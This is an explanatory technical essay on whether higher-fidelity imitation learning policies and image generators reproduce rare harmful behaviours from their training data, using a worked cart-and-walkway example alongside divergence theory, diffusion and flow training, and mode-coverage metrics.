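# Do more faithful imitators reproduce the rare harmful behaviours in their training data?

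## What can an imitator do with a rare harmful behaviour in its data?

In imitation learning, engineers train a model on recordings of someone doing a task, called demonstration data, rather than writing rules for the task or defining a score for the model to maximise. The data may include camera images and steering angles from a human driver, joint movements from a person operating a robot arm, chess games, or text. People drive, play and write imperfectly, so a large set of demonstrations usually contains a few collisions, blunders, or false and abusive statements.

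The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as a prediction problem. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how the engineer splits each recording into pairs of a situation and the action the demonstrator took, then adjusts the model until its output for every situation comes close to the recorded action. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN system learned to steer a vehicle from camera images this way in the late 1980s. Language model pretraining has the same form, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the action. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps an observation to an action or to a probability distribution over actions.

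Many situations allow more than one sensible action. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing driver who sometimes steers left around an obstacle and sometimes right. Each of these clusters of behaviour is a mode. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) defines modes more precisely. For a given observation, the demonstrators' actions fall into a finite number of sets with a gap between any two, and each set is one mode. Modes defined this way belong to an observation and not to the dataset as a whole, which matters a good deal for rare behaviours.

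Engineers train a regression policy, which outputs one action per observation, to minimise the squared distance between that action and the recorded one. The mean of a set of points has the smallest average squared distance to them, so a well-trained regression policy outputs the average of what the demonstrators did. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) describes minimising squared error as fitting a single bell curve of fixed width, which assumes that the actions have a single mode.

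A generative policy samples its action from a learned distribution. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) studies flow policies, which draw random noise and move it in small steps (nine in most of the paper's experiments) along a learned field until it becomes an action. The same observation with the same noise always gives the same action, so all the variety comes from the initial noise, as *MARS Policy* (2026) also stresses. Diffusion policies are similar. They use a network that predicts the noise in a corrupted action, so that the sampler can remove it step by step.

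Suppose we train several models on the same demonstrations, in which a share *h* of the actions belongs to some harmful mode. We then rank the models by fidelity, meaning how closely each model's measured behaviour matches the demonstrators' distribution of behaviour. The hypothesis is that a low-fidelity model produces the harmful mode at a rate well below *h*, perhaps never, and that the rate rises towards *h* as fidelity increases.

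A near-perfect imitator must, by definition, reproduce rare harmful behaviours at close to their rate in the data. Mismatch can be measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the demonstrators give to any one set of actions. If the harmful behaviour's rate *h* is 2% and the distance is 0.1%, the model must produce that behaviour between 1.9% and 2.1% of the time. If the distance is 2%, the model may never produce it and still look like an excellent imitator. The open question is whether the improvements engineers actually make to imperfect models help them match rare behaviours or only common ones.

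### A cart, an obstacle and a walkway

Suppose a point-sized cart must pass an obstacle that spans sideways positions from -0.5 m to +0.5 m, and the only choice is the sideways position at which it passes. Forty-nine percent of demonstrators steer to -1 m, 49% steer to +1 m, and 2% steer to +3 m, which is inside a pedestrian walkway that begins at +2.5 m. No demonstrator hits the obstacle.

A regression policy outputs the mean, 0.49 × (-1) + 0.49 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 m, so it never enters the walkway but hits the obstacle on every run. This is called mode averaging, which happens when a model that can represent only one mode produces an output between several.

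A somewhat richer policy fits a Gaussian, a bell curve with adjustable width, and samples from it. The mean stays at 0.06 m. The variance is 0.49 × 1 + 0.49 × 1 + 0.02 × 9 - 0.06² = 1.156, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.08 m. About 36% of samples fall between -0.5 m and 0.5 m, and about 1.2% beyond 2.5 m. An ideal generative policy that has learned all three modes at the right rates always avoids the obstacle but enters the walkway in 2% of runs. A policy can also produce only some of the modes even though its form could express all of them, which is called mode collapse. For example, a policy that always passes at +1 m has collapsed to one mode and does no harm.

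| Who or what steers | Hits the obstacle | Enters the walkway |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 0% | 2% |
| Regression policy | 100% | 0% |
| Gaussian policy | 36% | 1% |
| Generative policy, all three modes | 0% | 2% |
| Generative policy, collapsed to +1 m | 0% | 0% |

Walkway entries, the harm copied from the data, rise from the regression policy to the Gaussian to the three-mode policy, which is the most faithful of the three. The hypothesis predicts this rise, but the total share of harmful runs falls over the same three policies, from 100% to about 37% to 2%.

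Published experiments have found averaging similar to that in the example. Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues (2022), in *ABC*, drew demonstrations from two clusters around -1 and +1, and the cloned policy output -0.07. They then trained a simulated point to travel to one of two targets. Cloning earned a reward of 758 or 779 when the data covered a single target, but only 0.22 when the data covered both. Datres and colleagues built four navigation tasks, each with several valid routes. Their regression policy followed the invalid average route on all four and never succeeded.

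How much harm averaging does depends on what lies between the modes. Without the obstacle, 0.06 m would be a good place to pass, and the regression policy would have dropped the demonstrators' one bad habit without harm. But that result would depend on a lucky layout, and averaging is generally a poor filter for bad data. If a share *p* of the demonstrators steers to +3 m and the rest split evenly, the mean is 3*p* metres. Even a few bad demonstrations therefore shift the output towards +3 m, and the cart enters the walkway once *p* exceeds five sixths. Hudson and colleagues saw this effect in a simulated hopping robot. Cloning 200 expert runs gave a reward of 631. When they added 100 runs of random actions, the reward fell to 10, while a method designed to pick out the most common action still reached 527.

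### Copied harm and harm from imitation error

The walkway and the obstacle stand for two kinds of harm: copied harm, which the model reproduces from the demonstrations, and harm from imitation error, which is absent from the demonstrations and arises because the model imitates badly. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* lists sources of both. Human demonstrators overshoot turns and hesitate, so even a perfect imitator would inherit their faults. Imitation error can arise when the network is too small, the data misses parts of the task, or the sensors are noisy.

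The cause of a harmful outcome is not always clear from the outcome alone, but one test is to delete the harmful demonstrations and train again. Without these demonstrations, which made up 2% of the data, the Gaussian policy for the cart has a mean of 0 m and a standard deviation of 1 m. It hits the obstacle in 38% of runs, slightly more than before, and still enters the walkway in about 0.6%. Roughly half of its original walkway entries therefore came from a bell curve too wide for the data, rather than from copying the harmful demonstrations.

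Imitation errors can also compound over many steps. A small mistake takes the policy into a situation that no demonstrator visited, where its next action is likely to be worse. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in the worst case, a policy that errs with probability ε per step in the expert's situations can make up to T²ε extra mistakes over T steps. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, that is 10 mistakes per run, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't lead to further errors. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the same quadratic bound to agents built on language models.

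Ross and colleagues trained a policy to steer a kart in a video game by imitating an expert. It kept falling off the track however many expert laps they added, because the laps were much alike and contained no examples of recovery. In a second game, the cloned Mario got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data never showed how to get free from close up. Since bad demonstrations had not caused the kart's falls, Ross and colleagues could fix the problem without removing any. They let the policy drive, asked the expert for the right action in the situations it reached, and retrained it on the enlarged data. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off.

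Better imitation should reduce this kind of harm and, if the hypothesis is right, increase harm copied from the data. An overall accident count includes both kinds, so it may rise or fall and cannot show whether the hypothesis is right.

Even perfect fidelity would not make an imitator safer than its demonstrator. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator, gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and hands control back to the demonstrator with the remaining probability. They proved that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability under the imitator has an upper bound. In their toy case, a travel agent whose clients quit after unsuitable recommendations, the imitator handed control back about 487 times in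 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. This guarantee would keep the cart off the obstacle, which demonstrators never hit, but would give much less protection against driving onto a walkway that they enter one time in fifty.

### Expressiveness, capacity and fidelity

People who call an imitator "better" or "more powerful" often conflate expressiveness, capacity and fidelity. Expressiveness is the range of output distributions that a model's form allows, from a single value to any shape. Capacity is how much the model can store and compute, which is roughly its size. Fidelity, as defined above, is a measured result, and neither expressiveness nor capacity guarantees it.

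In the cart example, a regression network outputs 0.06 m even with a billion parameters, while a table of three positions and their probabilities reproduces the demonstrators' behaviour exactly with almost no capacity. In their robot experiments, Pan and colleagues separated capacity from the ability to represent a distribution by running the same networks both as flow policies and, with the noise fixed at zero, as regression policies.

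*Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) compared more and less expressive policies in a simulated claw machine, where the policy sees a picture of toys and picks a point to grab. A policy trained with squared error picked the average of the demonstrated points, which can lie between two toys. A Gaussian policy spread its samples around that average. A policy that divided each axis into bins could represent several modes but lost the link between the two coordinates, so some grabs combined the vertical position of one toy with the horizontal position of another. Only the diffusion model closely reproduced the shape of the data, though it still placed a few grabs outside any toy.

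Those stray grabs occur because a flow or diffusion sampler turns continuous noise into actions through a smooth function. If one noise value leads to -1 m and another to +1 m, the values between them lead to positions in between, unless the function is very steep there. Datres and colleagues call these in-between outputs bridges. On their two hardest tasks, with 16 valid routes each, generative policies covered nearly all the routes but succeeded in only 37% to 52% of runs. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports a similar result in simulated driving, where a basic diffusion policy could express both left and right turns but was inconsistent in complex city navigation. A real policy may therefore not achieve the 0% that the table gives for the three-mode cart.

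Mode coverage is one part of fidelity. It means how many of the data's modes a model produces and whether it produces them at the right rates. Counting modes alone can mislead. Datres and colleagues count a mode as represented if a policy gives it more than some threshold probability, which they set at 1% in one test. By that standard, the Gaussian cart represents the walkway mode as fully as the policy that learned it, because 1.2% of the cart's samples fall beyond 2.5 m. The method Datres and colleagues use to count modes in unlabelled data has a cut-off of 2.5%, which would miss the walkway entirely. These thresholds are reasonable for studying useful alternatives, but a rare harm can easily fall below them. Comparing rates is more informative. In a simulated kitchen, Pearce and colleagues found that people began with a particular burner in 10% of demonstrations and their diffusion policy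 did so in 7% of its runs.

A model that misses some of the demonstrators' behaviours may even be preferable. Training by likelihood minimises the forward KL divergence, a measure of mismatch that becomes infinite when the model gives zero probability to something the demonstrators did. The reverse KL divergence instead penalises actions that the demonstrators would not take. Ke and colleagues argue that when a policy cannot express every mode, minimising the reverse divergence fails more safely, because the policy commits to one way around the tree instead of aiming at the trunk. The cart that collapses to the common behaviour has a lower harm rate than the demonstrators because it drops the rare harmful one. But collapse can also remove a rare useful manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop.

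### Rare overall, rare in context

So far the cart has faced the same scene every time. Now suppose that in 25 of 1,000 recordings a parked lorry blocks the left side, and that 20 of those 25 demonstrators swerve to +3 m, onto the walkway, while five pass at +1 m. In the recordings without a lorry, 490 demonstrators pass at -1 m and 485 at +1 m. The walkway still accounts for 2% of passes across the whole dataset, but for 80% of those with a lorry in view.

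A regression policy that can see the lorry averages within that situation and outputs (20 × 3 + 5 × 1) / 25 = 2.6 m. It drives into the walkway every time a lorry appears, which is in 2.5% of all runs. A faithful generative policy would reduce this to 2%, the demonstrators' own rate. Averaging suppresses a minority behaviour and exaggerates a majority one, and which behaviour is in the minority depends on what the policy observes. The hypothesis is therefore plausible for behaviour that is rare in context, but a crude model may accurately copy behaviour that is rare overall if it is usual in some recognisable situation.

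Capacity matters here because the policy must be able to tell the situations apart. If the camera misses the lorry, or the network is too small to pick it out, all 1,000 recordings look alike and the output returns to 0.06 m. A larger regression network could therefore start entering the walkway with no change in expressiveness. Similarly, insults are rare in a large collection of writing but common in reply to other insults.

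The overall rate is also a poor predictor of how often the harm will occur in use. If the cart is used on a street where lorries block the left side half the time, a faithful imitator of these demonstrators will enter the walkway in 40% of its runs.

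## Why should a more expressive model recover rare behaviours?

Regression and generative policies have much the same training objective, which is to give high probability to the actions the demonstrators took. This is the main reason to expect a more expressive model to recover rare behaviours. A model's loss is higher when it gives too little probability to something the demonstrators did, and a model expressive enough to represent that behaviour can lower its loss by adding it. The reduction is smaller for rarer behaviours.

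### From squared error to likelihood

A short calculation explains why a regression policy outputs the mean. If the policy outputs *c* and the demonstrators' actions *a* for the same observation have mean *m*, the average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (*a* − *c*)² = variance of *a* + (*m* − *c*)²

The policy cannot change the variance, so the loss is lowest when *c* equals *m*. A flexible enough network can learn a separate mean for each observation, called the conditional mean. For the cart, the mean is 0.06 m, where the cart hits the obstacle and the loss is 1.16. At +1 m, where almost half of the demonstrators pass safely, the loss is 1.16 + 0.94² = 2.04. *Diffusion-2BC* points out that in practice a finite network sometimes settles on one mode instead of the mean.

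Maximum likelihood training instead looks for the model distribution *q* that gives the recorded actions the highest average log probability. If *p* is the demonstrators' distribution, the forward KL divergence is

KL(*p*‖*q*) = average over *p* of log *p*(*a*) − average over *p* of log *q*(*a*)

The first term depends only on the demonstrators, so raising the average log-likelihood lowers the divergence by the same amount.

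If *q* is a bell curve with centre *c* and a fixed width *s*, then −log *q*(*a*) equals the squared error (*a* − *c*)² divided by 2*s*², plus a constant. The regression policy therefore already minimises forward KL, but only over bell curves of fixed width, which cannot represent the cart's three modes. A more expressive model minimises the same objective over a wider family of distributions. If that family includes *p*, the minimum is at *q* = *p*, where every mode has its true rate.

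The argument also extends from single actions to whole runs. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the world's responses. The response probabilities are the same for the demonstrator and the policy, so they cancel when the two are compared. Ke and colleagues use this to show that behaviour cloning with a log-probability loss minimises the forward KL divergence between the demonstrator's and the policy's distributions of runs.

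### What it costs to leave out a rare mode

The reverse divergence, KL(*q*‖*p*), swaps the two distributions and averages over the model's own actions. Suppose the demonstrators show a behaviour at rate *r* and the model at rate *s*, and we ignore all other differences between them. Then

forward KL = *r* ln(*r*/*s*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *s*))

reverse KL = *s* ln(*s*/*r*) + (1 − *s*) ln((1 − *s*)/(1 − *r*))

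Both are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If a behaviour occurs in 2% of the training data and 0.2% of the model's outputs, the forward divergence is 0.02 × ln 10 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.998), or 0.046 − 0.018 = 0.028.

| Demonstrators' rate | Model's rate | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| 2% | 1 in a million | 0.18 | 0.020 |
| 2% | 0 | infinite | 0.020 |
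| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00014 | 0.00007 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.00036 | 0.00009 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | infinite | 0.0001 |

Neural networks that output probabilities rarely output exactly zero, so the finite entries matter more during training than the infinite ones. This makes the infinite entries a weaker reason to expect full coverage than they seem. A model that produces the 1-in-10,000 behaviour a hundred times too rarely has a divergence of 0.00036 nats, about the same as a model that splits a fifty-fifty choice 51.3 to 48.7.

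The slope of the loss is also small when a model gives a rare behaviour too little probability. Many models score each option and convert the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax. The derivative of the forward KL with respect to an option's score is then *s* − *r*, the model's probability for the option minus its rate in the data, so the upward push on a neglected option cannot exceed that rate. For a 1-in-10,000 behaviour, the push is at most 0.0001. A common option whose probability is off by one percentage point gets a push of 0.01, a hundred times that maximum.

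Diffusion models have the same difficulty. *Restrained Diffusion Bridges* (2026) attributes their poor accuracy in low-probability regions to the small number of training examples there. Simply showing the model more rare examples would not solve this, because it would then learn too high a rate for them.

Likelihood training also penalises a model only lightly for doing things no demonstrator did. Suppose no demonstrator hit the obstacle, but a model hits it in 2% of runs and otherwise matches the demonstrators. Its forward KL is −ln 0.98, or 0.02 nats, while its reverse KL is infinite. An engineer worried about collisions might prefer reverse KL, but it is harder to use because it requires the probability that a demonstrator would have taken the policy's own actions, whereas forward KL requires only recorded actions. The interactive methods of Ke and colleagues obtain this probability by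 asking an expert about the situations the policy reaches.

### How diffusion and flow policies learn a distribution

To train a diffusion policy, the engineer repeats the following steps many times:

1. Draw an observation and its recorded action *a*₀ from the data.
2. Pick a noise level and draw a random number ε from a standard bell curve. (An action with several coordinates needs one such number for each.)
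3. Mix the two into a noisy action, √ᾱ × *a*₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) × ε, where ᾱ runs from 1 (no noise) to 0 (nothing but noise).
4. Give the network the noisy action, the noise level and the observation, and have it predict ε.
5. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error of the prediction.

The loss is again a squared error, so the policy averages the modes while there is enough noise that several recordings could plausibly have produced the same noisy position. As the noise falls, each sample settles on one mode. For example, with a recording at +3 m, √ᾱ of 0.5 and ε of −1, the noisy position is 0.5 × 3 − 0.87 = 0.63 m. Recordings at +1 m or −1 m could have produced the same value with different noise. Given how common each recording is and how likely the required noise is, the odds are 68.8% for +1 m, 29.5% for −1 m and 1.7% for +3 m. The best estimate of the clean position is their weighted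 average, 0.44 m, which lies inside the obstacle. With much less noise (√ᾱ of 0.995), the same recording and ε give 2.9 m. Only the recording at +3 m could plausibly have produced that value, so the best estimate is 3 m.

This example also shows where a diffusion model learns how common each mode is. The 2% rate affects the best estimate at 0.63 m but has almost no effect at 2.9 m. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect using the score, the gradient of the log probability density, which a diffusion network learns when it predicts noise. When the modes are far apart, the score of the clean data barely depends on their proportions. At intermediate noise levels the modes overlap, so the score does depend on those proportions.

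Dennehy and colleagues prove that, for mixtures of two bell curves, a small diffusion loss guarantees accurate proportions. When the centres are nine standard deviations apart, the squared error in a mode's share is at most about 2.7 times the loss. An error of two percentage points hardly matters for an even split, but it could eliminate a 2% mode. The bound rules that out only when the loss is below about 0.00015.

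The link between diffusion training and likelihood is also looser than for a model that outputs probabilities directly. In *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, Song, Murray and colleagues (2021) proved that if the diffusion loss weights the noise levels in a particular way, it is an upper bound on forward KL, apart from a term for the mismatch between fully noised data and the sampler's starting noise. The plain squared error in the steps above uses a different weighting, so lowering it need not raise the likelihood. When Song and colleagues switched to the weighting from their proof, their image models consistently reached higher likelihoods but scored slightly worse on a standard measure of image quality.

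In flow training, the network predicts a velocity instead of noise. The engineer draws a noise value *x*₀, a recorded action *x*₁ and a time *t* between 0 and 1, and places a point on the straight line between them at (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *tx*₁. From this point, the time and the observation, the network predicts the velocity *x*₁ − *x*₀, again with squared error. The sampler then follows the predicted velocities from noise to action. According to *Improving Flow Matching by Aligning Flow Divergence* (2026), how to control the KL divergence efficiently in this kind of training is still an open problem.

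### The exact minimum replays the training data

With finite data, the best possible denoiser has a simple formula. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) derives it by writing the loss at a noisy point *x* as a weighted sum of squared distances to the training examples *y*ᵢ and setting the gradient to zero:

*D*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Each weight *w*ᵢ is the height at *x* of a bell curve centred on *y*ᵢ, with a width equal to the noise level. The weighted average of the examples is again the conditional mean. As the noise shrinks, the nearest example gets nearly all the weight, so the sampler ends up at a training example. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) likens the process to nearest-neighbour retrieval.

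Flow models behave the same way. Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* that the velocity field with the lowest possible loss leads only to training examples, and that real models produce new ones only because their networks fail to fit this field exactly. They trained a network with 34 million parameters on between 10 and 10,000 small photographs. With 10, the network fitted the ideal field closely and memorised the photographs. With more than about 3,000, it fitted the field less well and generated images much further from the training images.

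A model that takes no observation as input and reaches the exact minimum of its training loss would replay each training example equally often. If 20 of 1,000 recordings entered the walkway, 2% of its samples would too, which would confirm the hypothesis.

A policy's case is different because a camera hardly ever records exactly the same image twice. At each recorded image, the exact minimiser would return the one action that followed it. The loss does not constrain what the policy does at any other image, so the policy's rate of harm in a new scene depends on which recordings the network treats as similar. The theory of the exact minimum does not predict which ones those are.

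### Behaviours that never make it into the data

A model can only learn rates from the demonstrations it has. If a behaviour occurs at rate *r* and the demonstrations are independent, the probability that none of *n* demonstrations contains it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, for a 1% behaviour and 200 demonstrations, and 90% for a 1-in-10,000 behaviour and 1,000 demonstrations. A 95% chance of at least one example requires roughly 3/*r* demonstrations, which is about 300 for the 1% behaviour and 30,000 for the 1-in-10,000 behaviour.

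Chance can also make a rare behaviour too common in the training data. A 1-in-10,000 behaviour has a 2% chance of appearing in 200 demonstrations. If it appears once, it makes up 0.5% of the data, fifty times its true rate, and a model that matches the data perfectly will overproduce it. For behaviour that depends on context, *n* is the number of demonstrations that contain the relevant situation, which was 25 out of 1,000 in the lorry example.

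*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a bound that can be used to calculate how many demonstrations are enough to keep a cloned policy from dropping a rare behaviour entirely. Suppose an engineer has *N* candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrators' own, and chooses the one with the highest likelihood on *n* complete demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the chosen policy's runs and the demonstrators' is at most 2 ln(*N*/δ)/*n*. This distance adds up, over all possible runs, the squared difference between the square roots of the run's two probabilities. If the demonstrators produce a kind of run at rate *r* and a policy never does, the distance is at least *r*. So when this bound holds, the chosen policy cannot have dropped that kind of run if *n* exceeds 2 ln(*N*/δ)/*r*. With a million candidates and δ at 5%, that takes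 about 1,700 demonstrations for a 2% behaviour and about 336,000 for a 1-in-10,000 behaviour.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) goes further and describes imitation learning as essentially equivalent, in the worst case, to learning the demonstrators' trajectory distribution in Hellinger distance. This makes sense if the learner has no information about which outcomes matter, because good performance is then guaranteed only if it matches the whole distribution, including the bad runs.

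### When generative cloning matches the demonstrator

Hellinger distance is too strict for most robots, because their actions are continuous. Two policies whose steering angles always differ slightly could be at the maximum distance. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, therefore allow a tolerance ε. At each time step, they pair the demonstrator's runs with the policy's runs to minimise the share of pairs whose states or actions differ by more than ε. Their imitation loss is the largest such share over all time steps.

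They prove that this loss can be small even when the demonstrators switch between modes or base their actions on the distant past. The bound has one term for the tolerance and one for the generative model's errors, summed over the segments of the run. Errors therefore add up, and the quadratic growth in the worst case of Ross and colleagues does not occur. The proof relies on several assumptions:

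- The model outputs short sequences of simple feedback controllers, which bring the robot back towards the intended path after a small disturbance. Some procedure must supply such controllers for every demonstrated path.
- The robot's dynamics are smooth. Block and colleagues say that stabilising systems that make and break contact with objects remains unsolved.
- The policy sees the full state of the system and knows how far into the run it is.
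- Its action probabilities change gradually between nearby observations. The training procedure can ensure this by adding noise to the observations, provided that the policy adds the same noise again when it acts.
- The network can represent the correct scores, and there are enough demonstrations. The number required grows polynomially as ε shrinks.

The bound must be very tight to ensure that the model reproduces rare harmful behaviours. If a run has 20 segments, the model's average error per segment must be below 0.1% for the sum to be below 2%. Above that, the policy could completely drop a behaviour with a frequency of 2% without violating the bound.

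Matching the demonstrators at each time step is also weaker than matching whole runs. Suppose 2% of demonstrators are on the walkway at each of ten time steps. They could be the same 2% throughout, or a different 2% each time, in which case 20% of runs enter the walkway. Block and colleagues guarantee a match over whole runs only under further conditions, including a limit on how far back the demonstrator remembers.

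Block and colleagues scored task performance in their simulations, not how often a rare behaviour appeared, so the results support the practical advice more than they test the theory on rare behaviour. In a simulated quadrotor, a policy trained on one demonstration with feedback controllers and noise did better than a policy trained on ten demonstrations with neither. In three manipulation tasks, policies trained with substantial noise performed much better if they also added noise when acting.

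### From the theory to a trained model

The theory predicts that a model will reproduce a rare behaviour at the rate found in its training data if four conditions hold. The data must contain enough examples of the behaviour. The network must have enough capacity to recognise the situations where it occurs, and common tasks often compete for that capacity. Training must come close to the minimum of the loss, and the sampler must draw from the learned distribution without altering it.

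A model may underproduce rare behaviour because its training ended too soon, even if it has the data and capacity to learn that behaviour. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) studied diffusion models trained on synthetic data built from hierarchical rules. The models first produced valid new samples and later began to repeat training examples, on average repeating common ones before rare ones. Expressive policies can also collapse to a few modes during training.

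Sampling can change the rates even after training has gone well. The best-known way is to lower the temperature, which shifts probability towards common outputs, but a diffusion model's noise schedule can also matter. Dennehy and colleagues trained diffusion models on encoded images of handwritten ones and eights, 40% of them ones. With a standard schedule, the share of ones in the output had a relative error of 1%. With a schedule that passed quickly through the informative noise levels, the error was 31%, although the digits looked about as good. Unfavourable schedules also distorted the proportions when they sampled from a simple mixture using its exact score and 100 coarse steps. Neither experiment included a rare mode. But if the same 31% relative error applied to a harmful behaviour with a true rate of 2%, the model would produce it in about 1.4% or 2.6% of runs, and nobody would notice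 the error by looking at individual samples.

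## Do image generators cover the rare parts of their training data?

An image generator imitates a collection of pictures much as a policy imitates demonstrations, and researchers have measured mode coverage for longer in image generators than in policies. Diffusion and flow models cover more of their training data than earlier adversarial generators, and they produce common classes at roughly the same rates as in the data. They usually produce rare classes and extreme values less often than in the data, or with less variety. Guidance, a popular way of sharpening the images, makes this shortfall worse.

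### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a generator's images that resemble real ones. Recall is the share of real images that the generator could have produced. Suppose a dataset contains 49% cats, 49% dogs and 2% foxes.

| What the generator produces | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Only cats | 100% | 49% |
| Cats and dogs equally, no foxes | 100% | 98% |
| Cats and dogs equally, with 0.2% foxes | 100% | 100% |
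| All three at the right ratio, but half the images are meaningless blurs | 50% | 100% |

These are the extreme values of a curve that Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) defined in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*. If *p* and *q* are the shares of one kind of image in the data and in the output, each value of a parameter λ gives one point on the curve:

precision = sum of min(λ*p*, *q*), recall = sum of min(*p*, *q*/λ)

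A very large λ gives the precision in the table and a very small one gives the recall. At λ = 1, both equal one minus the total variation distance. For the generator with too few foxes, that is 98.2%, so the tenfold shortfall lowers both by only 1.8 points. To apply the formula to photographs, Sajjadi and colleagues use a trained classifier to convert each image to a list of features, sort the real and generated images into 20 clusters, and compare the shares in each cluster. The average cluster holds 5% of the images, so the foxes might share a cluster with other images.

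Many later papers use the version from *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019), which works as follows:

1. Take 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images and compute their features.
2. Around each real image, draw a sphere that just reaches its third-nearest real neighbour. Do the same for the generated images.
3. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one real image's sphere.
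4. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one generated image's sphere.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues restricted the input noise of StyleGAN, a face generator, to values near the centre. At the strongest restriction, precision was high because the faces were realistic, but recall was zero because they were all alike.

This recall is a poor test for rare content because it measures whether the generator can produce something, not how often it does. Isolated images also get large spheres, so a handful of generated foxes could cover most of the real ones. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) showed this problem by replacing more and more of the handwritten digits 1 to 9 with zeros. Standard precision and recall did not change until the other digits were completely gone. In *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, Sykes, Simon and colleagues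 (2025) show how to estimate the whole precision-recall curve and point out that several well-known metrics capture only its extremes.

### Why adversarial generators drop modes

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator improves by changing the images that the discriminator rejects, so it is not directly penalised for never making a certain kind of image.

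*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) summarises two explanations for why GANs drop modes. The first is that GAN training may behave like minimising the reverse KL divergence, which penalises missing modes only lightly. The second is that a discriminator of practical size cannot, in general, detect that modes are missing. The first explanation is probably incomplete, because *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) reports that removing the randomness from training largely prevented mode dropping, even though the objective was unchanged.

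*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) compared the objects in a GAN's pictures of churches with those in its training photographs, and found that the GAN left out people, cars and fences. Sajjadi and colleagues found that GANs tended to have high precision and low recall. Variational autoencoders, which maximise a lower bound on the likelihood, tended to produce blurrier images with better coverage, as the theory of forward KL would suggest.

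Diffusion models improved on this. *Boost-and-Skip* (2025) cites 2022 work by Sehwag and co-authors for the view that diffusion models, unlike GANs, learn even rare examples effectively. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two more directly. Zhang and colleagues trained both on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, and used one classifier to label 40 attributes in real and generated faces. BigGAN, a large GAN, matched the data's attribute rates considerably less closely than a large diffusion model did, even though the two had similar scores for overall quality.

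### How accurate are the rates?

For attributes with a clear boundary, such as baldness or eyeglasses, the large diffusion model's rates differed from the data's by an average of 0.71 percentage points, and by 0.98 points on DeepFashion, a set of clothing photographs. For attributes that are a matter of degree, such as smiling, the average differences were 3.25 and 4.73 points respectively. But many images lie near the classifier's cut-off for these attributes, so a slight change in the images can change many labels.

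For an attribute that 2% of faces have, an error of 0.71 percentage points is about a third of the true rate. Zhang and colleagues average absolute differences, so their figure does not show whether rare attributes became rarer. They found larger shifts in a smaller diffusion model, which supports the idea that capacity helps a model get the rates right.

In *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, Khilar (2026) measured how often diffusion models generated each class in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which each of ten classes makes up 10%. A model called EDM, using its standard sampler, missed these rates by roughly a tenth on average. An older model, DDPM, did worse, with frogs making up 19% of its images and dogs and ships about 6% each.

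Khilar also checked whether EDM had learned the classes incorrectly. When he reweighted the real images to EDM's class proportions, they matched the model's behaviour during sampling about as closely as two halves of the real data matched each other. The network's main error with classes was therefore in how often it drew each one. Steering the sampler with a classifier reduced the average error from about 13% to 5%, with no loss of image quality. When measured with a second classifier, the error fell from 12% to 7%.

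CIFAR-10 has no rare classes, so this tests accuracy under easy conditions. If a balanced class can fall from 10% to 6%, a class that starts at 1% may well be harder to get right.

### Rare classes and extreme values

When users request a class by name, they decide how often it appears, so a model's weakness on rare classes shows up in the quality and variety of the images instead. In *CORAL*, Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion models trained on unbalanced data produce worse and less varied images of rare classes. Inside the network, the features of rare classes overlap with those of common ones, so images of rare classes take on features of common ones. A policy with the same fault would bring its everyday behaviour into unusual situations.

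*Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, on classes that were scarce in its training data. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, precision was 0.70 but recall was only 0.15. On a collection of bird species, they were 0.75 and 0.14. An improved sampling method raised recall to only 0.17–0.19.

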